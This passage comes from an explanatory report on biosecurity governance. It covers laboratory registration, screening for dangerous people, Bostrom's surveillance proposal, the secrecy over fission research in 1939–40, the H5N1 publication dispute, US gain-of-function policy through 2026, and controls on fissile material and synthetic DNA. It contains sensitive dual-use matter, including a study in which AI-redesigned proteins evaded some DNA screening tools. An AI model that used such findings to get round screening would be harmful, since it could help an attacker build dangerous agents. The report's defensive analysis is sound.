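British authorities learn about more of this work. Under a law passed in December 2001, laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins must notify the Home Office. The police can ask who has access, and the home secretary can order a laboratory to exclude someone. Separate safety rules require anyone who plans genetic engineering in a laboratory to notify the safety regulator before using the premises for the first time. These rules apply to private firms and hobbyists as well as universities, regardless of who funds the work.

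Denmark went further in 2008 by requiring a licence for dangerous organisms and for some related equipment and know-how. One specialist agency handles the licences and inspects private companies on the same terms as public laboratories. Denmark has about six million people and a modest number of relevant sites, so the scheme might cost far more to run in the United States.

Neither system would necessarily have found a man like Zhu, who lied about his name and was unlikely to register. But either would have helped once an official noticed the hose. When the law requires people to register this kind of work, an official who finds it unregistered can act at once, without first having to prove what is in the vials.

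### Ten dangerous people in a million

Governments could try to identify dangerous people as well as register places, but this is difficult because dangerous people are so rare. Suppose that a million people have the skills to cause serious harm and ten of them intend to. Suppose also that a test catches 99% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, which is much better than any real test of intentions. It would probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged people would be dangerous.

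Repeating the exercise with a new, equally good test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the previous test's.

| Tests failed | Dangerous people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

In practice the tests' mistakes would be related, because a harmless person who works odd hours, dislikes the government and orders unusual supplies may set off all three. In 2004 the wife of Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, died in her sleep. Police answering the emergency call at their home noticed laboratory equipment that he used in his exhibitions, and federal agents detained him and searched the house. The bacteria they found were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge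 did not dismiss the case until 2008.

The rate of ten in a million is an assumption, and the true rate may be much lower. Righetti's estimates imply one attacker a year among 12 million capable people. At that rate, the test would flag more than 100,000 innocent people for each real attacker.

Screening may still be useful despite this, depending on what happens to the people it flags. If an investigator spent a day on each, 10,000 cases would occupy about 45 investigators for a year, a small effort compared with the harm of an epidemic that might kill millions. If everyone flagged lost their job, a thousand people would lose their careers for each dangerous person removed. Weak signals can therefore justify another look, but not much more.

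Tips tend to be better evidence than profiles because somebody has usually seen something specific. The sister of Jason Clampit, the Arkansas man convicted of making ricin, knew what he was doing, and a profile of Arkansas residents would not have revealed it.

### The case for watching everybody

Bostrom argues that tips and selective checks would not be enough if somebody discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction, because police would have to stop almost every attack while it was being prepared. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because one person with a sufficiently destructive technology would be enough.

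To show what monitoring everyone could involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, or less than 1% of the world's output. It might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

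His strongest argument is that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning if a blogger explained how to misuse a newly published result. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this would risk tyranny, but argues that a system designed carefully in calm times might be safer than one a frightened government rushed out after losing a city. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system.

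Bostrom does not conclude that governments should do this, and his argument depends on a discovery that nobody is known to have made.

### What could go wrong

The most serious objection, which Bostrom himself raises, is that rulers could use such a system to crush opposition. Switching it off would not remove the danger, because a later government could switch it back on. Democracies have misused much weaker tools. In 2013 the internal watchdog of the US National Security Agency (NSA) described 12 cases over the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. Twelve is a small number for such a large agency, but it includes only the abuses that were discovered.

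Privacy matters even if nobody abuses the system. Bostrom expects that people who know they are always being recorded might become guarded and conventional. This could also damage security, because a researcher may be more willing to discuss a foolish idea, and a colleague to raise a concern, if neither expects a police visit. Las Vegas investigators learned of Zhu's house because a worker chose to speak to them.

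Monitoring everyone in the world would also take about eight million officers, if each could watch 1,000 people. If these officers were as likely to intend serious harm as the million skilled people in the earlier example, about 80 of them would, and they would know what the system looks for and how it responds. In the system Bostrom describes, other officials and AI watch the officers, which would reduce this problem but give more people access. Thieves would also target the records. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background-check files on more than 21 million people.

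False alarms would be another burden. Even if the AI wrongly flagged each person only once in a million days, monitoring eight billion people would produce 8,000 false alarms a day. Many would come from laboratories, where harmless and harmful work can look identical on camera. UN inspectors could walk through Iraq's Al Hakam plant and question its managers, and they still needed four years to establish that it had made biological weapons.

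Strict monitoring can also hinder useful research. In October 2001 Iowa State University destroyed anthrax samples that its scientists had collected over decades, partly because guarding them had become a burden. The collection might have helped investigators trace that year's anthrax letters. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that the number of papers on select agents per million dollars of funding had fallen two- to fivefold after the new laws. Some of this fall would probably have happened without the laws, because funding rose very fast after 2001 and new laboratories take years to produce results.

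Bostrom would accept locking up many innocent people if the danger were plain. He thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. But a government relying on the single test described above would lock up about 1,000 for every plotter, and most governments would be using a much less accurate one.

His more modest proposals, which include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers, licences for amateur biologists, and closer tracking of important materials and equipment, face fewer of these objections. They mostly apply to places, purchases and specific jobs, so they expose far fewer innocent people to suspicion. Licences would do little about someone like Zhu unless the companies that sold him pathogens also had to check that he held one.

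## Can dangerous research be restricted or kept secret?

In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing research on nuclear fission, but the attempt failed within about two months. A second attempt in 1940 largely worked. By then much of Europe was at war, and nearly all the relevant American papers passed through a few editors who were willing to hold them back. Scientists and governments have since tried to restrict research in biology, where many more people can do the work and publish it.

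### Fission, 1939 and 1940

In the mid-1930s Leo Szilard patented his ideas for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to the historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he also suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted to make money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

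When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" In his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard says Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and put the chance at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

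On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris, that physicists might agree to stop publishing and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that each fission releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed, but said he would go along with the majority, and asked the journal to delay publication.

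Then Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the most important fact, the number of neutrons released. He thought that if the Americans stopped sharing their results, Joliot would have to do the same.

Szilard's friends nearly organised a general agreement that journals would accept papers as usual, to record who was first, but delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. A rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* also agreed.

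Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and could scarcely believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought a bomb was many years away. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided to publish everything. Szilard says Pegram was partly misled, because Rabi had concluded that the secret was out after finding that a physicist in Illinois knew the results. That physicist had learned them from Szilard under a promise of secrecy.

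In April 1939 the French group published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. Within days German scientists wrote to their government about the possible uses of fission, and the army started a uranium programme that year. German scientists could probably have found the number themselves, since fission had been discovered in Germany and the French and Columbia groups had detected the neutrons independently within weeks of each other.

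Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard held back a paper on how to build a reactor at the request of the government's uranium committee. That spring physicists also withheld three findings: that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that a bomb needed only a modest amount of one rare form of uranium. In June two Californian physicists published a paper on the element that decays into plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to check papers before American journals printed them.

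The carbon result is the best evidence that secrecy helped. German physicists measured carbon too, but probably used an impure sample, and their project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. They might have noticed the error if Fermi had published. However, some historians think the German army knew purer carbon would work and rejected it as too expensive. Secrecy also gave the Soviet Union a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this suggested a weapons project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so the clue probably did the Allies little harm.

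### When one dissenter is enough

Joliot's refusal illustrates what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each release something on their own, the decision falls to whoever is most in favour of releasing it. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them has misjudged the danger.

Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each scientist who knows of the finding has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it.

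| Scientists who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

With 20 scientists, about 19 would be expected to favour silence, but the finding would still probably come out. If all 20 voted and accepted the majority's decision, the chance of a mistaken release would be about one in two billion. Fermi followed this rule in Washington, but Joliot had little reason to because he didn't believe there was a real majority.

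The two-billion figure depends on the scientists making their mistakes independently. But they read the same papers and share the same hopes for their field, so a majority can easily be wrong together. A rule that lets anyone block publication can keep useful findings hidden. If publishing would do good and each of 20 people had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the finding would stay hidden 64% of the time. Most research is harmless, so it makes sense to ask for collective decisions only about a few unusually dangerous results.

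A single journal, like Joliot, can undo the restraint of others, since an author needs only one to accept a paper. In 2018 a Canadian team published an account of recreating horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed extinct. Critics feared that the work would help somebody recreate smallpox. Two journals had already turned the paper down, though not necessarily for security reasons.

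### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, independently reached a similar result. The US government had funded the work.

H5N1 rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily among them, but it kills many of those it does infect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites 860 confirmed cases since 2003, 454 of them fatal. It gives the death rate as 58%, but its numbers work out to 53%, and the true rate is probably lower because doctors miss mild cases. The 1918 flu had a death rate of about 2.5% and killed at least 50 million people.

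In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions of two studies on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not enforce this. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

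Publishing only part of each paper proved impractical. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to see the details, but nobody could find a workable way to give them only to the right people. In February a World Health Organization meeting, mostly of flu specialists, favoured full publication. At the end of March the advisory board changed its mind after considering revised versions, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and members had also heard more about the benefits for monitoring outbreaks. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*, and granted it. Both papers were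 in print by the end of June.

Supporters of the research argued that H5N1 might evolve the same ability naturally, and that scientists who knew the warning signs could spot it earlier and design vaccines. Anthony Fauci, whose institute funded flu research, wrote in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory.

Opponents of the experiments worried about misuse and accidents. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued that the experiments put the public at unnecessary risk, according to Harvard Magazine's *Marc Lipsitch says avian flu experiments risk public health* (2014). They calculated that if ten laboratories did such work for ten years, with the accident rate of comparable American laboratories, there would be a nearly 20% chance that at least one worker would be infected.

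In *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Wain-Hobson objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began. He also points out that the next pandemic was a coronavirus, not a flu, but one pandemic is weak evidence against watching for flu. H5N1 has spread widely among American dairy cattle since 2024, and laboratories check samples for mutations that earlier research linked to adaptation to mammals. The benefit is probably real, although it is hard to say how much these two papers added to it.

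Wain-Hobson's complaint about timing is much stronger. By the time the advisory board saw the papers, the viruses had already been made and Fouchier had described his at a conference. The board could only decide how much to print about work that was already in the news.

### Who would learn something new?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Lewis and colleagues argue that its size depends partly on who the likely adversaries are.

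- **A few skilled adversaries.** A state weapons laboratory has probably made an easy discovery already or soon will. Publishing it costs little and helps defenders.
- **Many unskilled adversaries.** A discovery that experts find easy may still stop most amateurs. Publishing it removes that obstacle for all of them at once.

Suppose a state laboratory would need six months to reach a result that only one amateur in 1,000 would ever reach. Publication saves the laboratory six months, but it also gives the result to the other 999 amateurs. Their access matters less if they lack the tacit knowledge to use it.

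By this reasoning, hiding the existence of the neutrons would have gained the Allies little in 1939 because Germany was a skilled adversary, but the carbon measurement was worth hiding because even skilled people could get it wrong. With H5N1, Lewis and colleagues treat nature as another adversary. Publishing details helps people who would misuse them, but withholding them makes it harder to watch for a natural pandemic.

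They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the most hazardous piece to publish is the hardest one still missing. That piece may be a practical technique, so a dull paper that explains a difficult skill could do more harm than one that makes headlines.

Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not stop. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Even a warning can be an information hazard. Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme.

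They suggest several options between full publication and secrecy, such as checking who is asking for the details, or not drawing attention to a possible misuse. AI may have made the second option less effective. If much of its value to novices comes from finding information, as the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio suggested, they may now more easily find details that nobody has highlighted.

### American rules from 2012 to 2025

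The US government responded to the bird flu dispute mainly by attaching conditions to research money. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review work that could make certain pathogens more harmful. If milder measures weren't enough, agencies could classify the research or stop paying for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). In 2013 the government added conditions for H5N1 and 14 other agents. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) describes these as a direct response to the controversy. Rules for universities followed in September 2014.

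Accidents then changed the debate. In October 2014, after an anthrax exposure earlier that year at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, lifted the pause in December 2017. Proposals to make viruses more dangerous would then need an extra review before NIH decided whether to fund them, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Klotz and Koblentz, two arms-control specialists, found the review's principles reasonable but thought its process could be stronger. The health department reviewed only a handful of projects over the next five years, partly because the agency that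 wanted to fund the work decided which proposals to send for review.

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the issue because the United States had helped fund research on bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. The origin of the virus is still disputed. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that put more studies under special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work (Zimmer and Mueller, The New York Times, 2024).

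President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order called for a replacement within 120 days and a new policy on screening DNA orders. Two days later, NIH said it would stop considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research, Reason (2025) reports. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH later ended support for such work in countries of concern, such as China, or where oversight was inadequate. It suspended the rest, the notice says. The replacement policy came more than ten months late, so the suspension lasted over a year.

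### The 2026 policy, step by step

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, covers research on any biological agent, depending on what the research might lead to. Earlier rules applied mostly to listed organisms.

Research counts as "dangerous gain-of-function" if it could seriously harm society, for example by damaging public health or farming, and if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, and reviving an extinct agent.

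| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function, which might lead to one of the seven outcomes | Allowed after a federal review to make sure it is not the banned kind |
| Work in a country of concern, or work abroad by an institution or person of concern | Banned |
| Other risky work in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after a risk assessment |

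A scientist who wants a grant goes through the following steps.

1. The scientist decides whether the proposal fits either gain-of-function definition and signs a statement. An official at the scientist's institution certifies the application.
2. If the proposal might fit, the scientist and a local committee of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering funding it, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming the banned kind.
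4. A single federal review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides. Reviews for emergencies or national security should take no more than 30 days.
5. The local committee checks funded work at least once a year. If the research may have become the banned kind, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The federal review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists deny any such risk. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* adds that a false statement could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses.

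The list-based rules would probably have missed the 2001 mousepox experiment, because mousepox was not on the select agent list. The new policy could have applied, because the harms it covers include information hazards. But the Australian researchers didn't expect their result, so the policy would most likely have taken effect only once the virus existed. They would then have had to stop and report it, and somebody would still have had to decide what to publish.

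The policy is much looser about AI. It does not ban research done purely on a computer, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The restrictions start when a scientist proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will also set up a group to follow developments in AI and biology. Exempting computer work spares much harmless software research, but it also means that someone could publish a dangerous design without breaking the ban, as long as nobody had federal money to build it.

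### The dispute over the policy

The government argues that some research is too risky to fund at all. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the government should protect Americans, "not fund research that could put them at risk", according to his department, HHS. Officials also argue that judging research by its consequences is better than relying on a short list of pathogens, and that scientists, universities and agencies should all answer for what they approve. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and notes that it would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

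Many microbiologists object to the wording. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between "dangerous" and "potential" work unclear. It expects the ban to leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill.

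The complaint about ambiguity is justified. The policy allows potential gain-of-function research after review, but its definition of a risk plan states that the plan is not a way to allow such research. The policy also bans dangerous work outright, yet a footnote directs reviewers to weigh medical benefits against possible harm. A cautious university could easily refuse projects that the government would have accepted, because it might lose five years of funding if it made a mistake.

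Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out anything from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally.

How the policy works will depend on guidance that agencies have yet to write. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives departments 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance, though one passage allows 180. Neither the body nor the guidance seems to have appeared by early December. Until both exist, the research that NIH flagged in 2025 stays suspended, including any that reviewers would eventually approve.

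### What funding rules cannot reach

According to the first footnote of the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. The policy leaves private funding to a working group. Institutions without federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, and refusing may count against them if they apply for money later, but this is little deterrent to a company that never plans to apply. The horsepox team worked in Canada with money from an American drug company, so a ban on federal funding would not have stopped it.

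Universities with federal grants must report privately funded gain-of-function work once a year, but the policy doesn't require them to stop it. The reporting requirement would still have helped in 2022, when Boston University researchers made a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. NIH officials said the university should have told them first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and didn't have to tell NIH.

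Only legislation can close most of these gaps. In 2023, Florida banned research on enhanced pandemic pathogens within the state, regardless of who funds it. The magazine Reason reports that biosafety advocates also want a reviewer outside the department that funds the research, which would require an act of Congress. The 2026 policy calls its review body independent, but the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision.

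## Can controls on materials, equipment and AI models stop misuse?

A control on a material or tool works best when an attacker needs the item, can't easily make it, and can get it from only a few suppliers. An attacker who doesn't need the item will use something else. If hundreds of companies sell it, the attacker only has to find a careless one. For example, restricting sales of the simple broth in which laboratories grow bacteria would achieve little because hobbyists already mix their own. The example comes from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

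| | Does an attacker need it? | Is it hard to make? | Are there few suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, for any nuclear bomb | Yes | Yes, nearly all of them governments |
| Synthetic DNA | Only to build or redesign an organism | Long pieces are | About 200 companies sell long pieces |
| AI model on its developer's servers | No, but it may help | Yes, for the strongest models | Yes |
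| Open-weight AI model | No, but it may help | No, because copying is nearly free | No, anyone with a copy can share it |

The number of legitimate users also matters, because they bear much of the burden of controls. Few people outside governments need plutonium, but ordinary laboratories all over the world order DNA.

### Fissile material

A bomb's chain reaction needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it takes another specialised plant. A group without such plants has to steal or buy the material.

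The world's stock is estimated at about 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. A bomb needs only kilograms, so controlling these materials depends on guarding them well. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former Soviet nuclear sites had poor locks and unpaid staff, and in December 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States paid for better security at Russian sites and flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons programme and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

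These measures place little burden on honest users, because most power stations run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. No private group is known to have collected enough material for one, although Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda were both interested in nuclear weapons.

Controls on nuclear material work less well against states, which can build plants to make their own. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear equipment as well as material. But many ordinary engineering firms can make parts for an enrichment plant, as A. Q. Khan's network showed. Export controls have probably made bombs slower and more expensive to build, but they did not stop Pakistan or North Korea.

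### Is synthetic DNA a similar case?

Synthetic DNA is made to order, by a company or a machine, from a sequence the customer supplies. Researchers use it to develop vaccines, gene therapies and crops. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook University in New York used it to make poliovirus without starting from live virus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). IFP estimates that the genetic material, which cost $300,000 then, would now cost less than $1,000.

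Sentinel Bio and its partners assessed more than 200 other points at which a control might stop a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. An order for it also shows what the customer wants to make, unlike an order for pipettes. Long, accurate pieces are difficult to manufacture, so only about 200 companies sell them. A third of those companies are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU.

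The case for screening DNA orders is good, but it applies only to organisms that somebody builds or redesigns. Larry Wayne Harris's plague bacteria, the Rajneesh sect's salmonella and the anthrax of 2001 all came from living cultures. There is no known case of anyone making a biological weapon with synthetic DNA, so screening protects mainly against possible future attacks. IFP accepts that controlling live pathogens is comparably important.

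### Two decades of voluntary checks

Synthesis screening checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. The supplier confirms the customer's identity and, if the software flags the order, asks whether they have a legitimate reason for it. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it.

Companies started screening orders themselves. Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first, agreed to test screening software after the attacks of 2001. Firms also had commercial reasons, since a scandal would hurt the whole industry and they wanted to shape any rules before Congress wrote bad ones.

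Congress had already alarmed manufacturers with a 2004 law that made it a crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission. The law covered any virus with at least 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine. Manufacturers feared that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony, and two years later the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the law.

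In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used a fake company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA, which was delivered to a house in London. The story increased pressure on suppliers to agree on standards. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper system in which software, without human experts, would check orders against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics said it was weaker than what many firms already did, and its backers dropped it within months. That November five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promised to screen both orders and customers.

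Government guidance followed in 2010, but it was voluntary even for scientists with federal grants. The 2024 framework was the first to make screening a condition of federal research money, but it let suppliers certify their own compliance. It was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

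Voluntary screening gives careless companies an advantage. Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a rival that skips it may win the sale. His company would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same costs, but that doesn't make him wrong about the incentive.

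### What tests of screening found

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, filled orders from a fictitious organisation that proper checks should have stopped. IFP reports that experts argued fiercely over the method of a similar 2025 study, but says unpublished studies support the general conclusion. IFP's writers worked on one of those unpublished studies.

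A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers followed the government's guidance. Both results could be right, because a company can run the recommended checks and still approve an order it should have refused.

Zakaria and colleagues also report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The total includes many companies that sell only short pieces of DNA, and some suppliers may screen without saying so. Franz (2026) writes in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* that the consortium's members account for most of the world's commercial capacity. But an attacker can choose which company to order from, so a small supplier that doesn't screen matters as much as a large one.

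Researchers led by Microsoft tested screening tools by using AI to redesign proteins of concern so that they looked unlike the originals. The team's paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that not all the tools could reliably detect the new versions. Franz reports that after developers updated the software, the tools missed roughly 3% in later tests. That is a large improvement, and a missed sequence is dangerous only if the redesigned protein still works. In early experiments with harmless proteins, redesigned versions often didn't work.

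Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening still has weaknesses, and that recent technical advances have made the usual checks insufficient by themselves. They work for Sentinel Bio, which has put a good deal of money into screening, and they say the organisation would shift its priorities if screening stopped being a robust defence.

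### How many suppliers have to screen?

IFP proposes that more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders by 2030. In a simplified version of its model, a supplier that screens catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. A refusal may end the attempt, because the police intervene or the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker tries another supplier at random, so the chance of being caught depends on the share of suppliers that screen.

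| Suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance of success if half of refusals end the attempt | Attacker's chance of success if one refusal in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

Screening by a few suppliers achieves very little, and each further increase in coverage helps more than the last. Reporting refused buyers matters about as much as coverage. If 80% of suppliers screen but rarely report the buyers they refuse, an attacker can keep trying other suppliers and still succeeds four times out of five.

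The calculation assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. If they could, they would go to one that doesn't, and the share of suppliers that screen would make no difference. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

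The comparison with LoJack supports secrecy, but it doesn't show that partial screening would work. LoJack reduced car theft when only 2% of cars had it, whereas IFP's own model shows little benefit until more than half of suppliers screen. One likely reason is that professional thieves steal many cars, so even a small risk per theft adds up, while an attacker may need only one successful order.

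### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), fifteen months after the deadline in Trump's order. It takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

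A certified supplier has to do the following:

- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders that it can't resolve;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST, the US measurement and standards agency, will decide which sequences count as dangerous and test both the systems and the suppliers, instead of relying on companies to vouch for themselves.

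The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A supplier can't check jobs on a machine it has already sold, so the machine must run only jobs that a verified screening system has approved. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The False Claims Act also applies, as it does under the July 2026 policy on high-risk research.

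NSTM-6 doesn't cover buyers who use only private money. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. NTI points out that companies with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to. Under the policy, officials should encourage its use for all orders, but it gives them no means of doing so.

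Certification may also make it easier to tell which suppliers screen, because grant holders need to know which ones they can use. A law that covered every supplier would mostly avoid this problem, since an attacker would have to assume that any company in the country might screen.

### Two bills in Congress

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), would cover private buyers too. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would give the commerce secretary a year to write binding rules.

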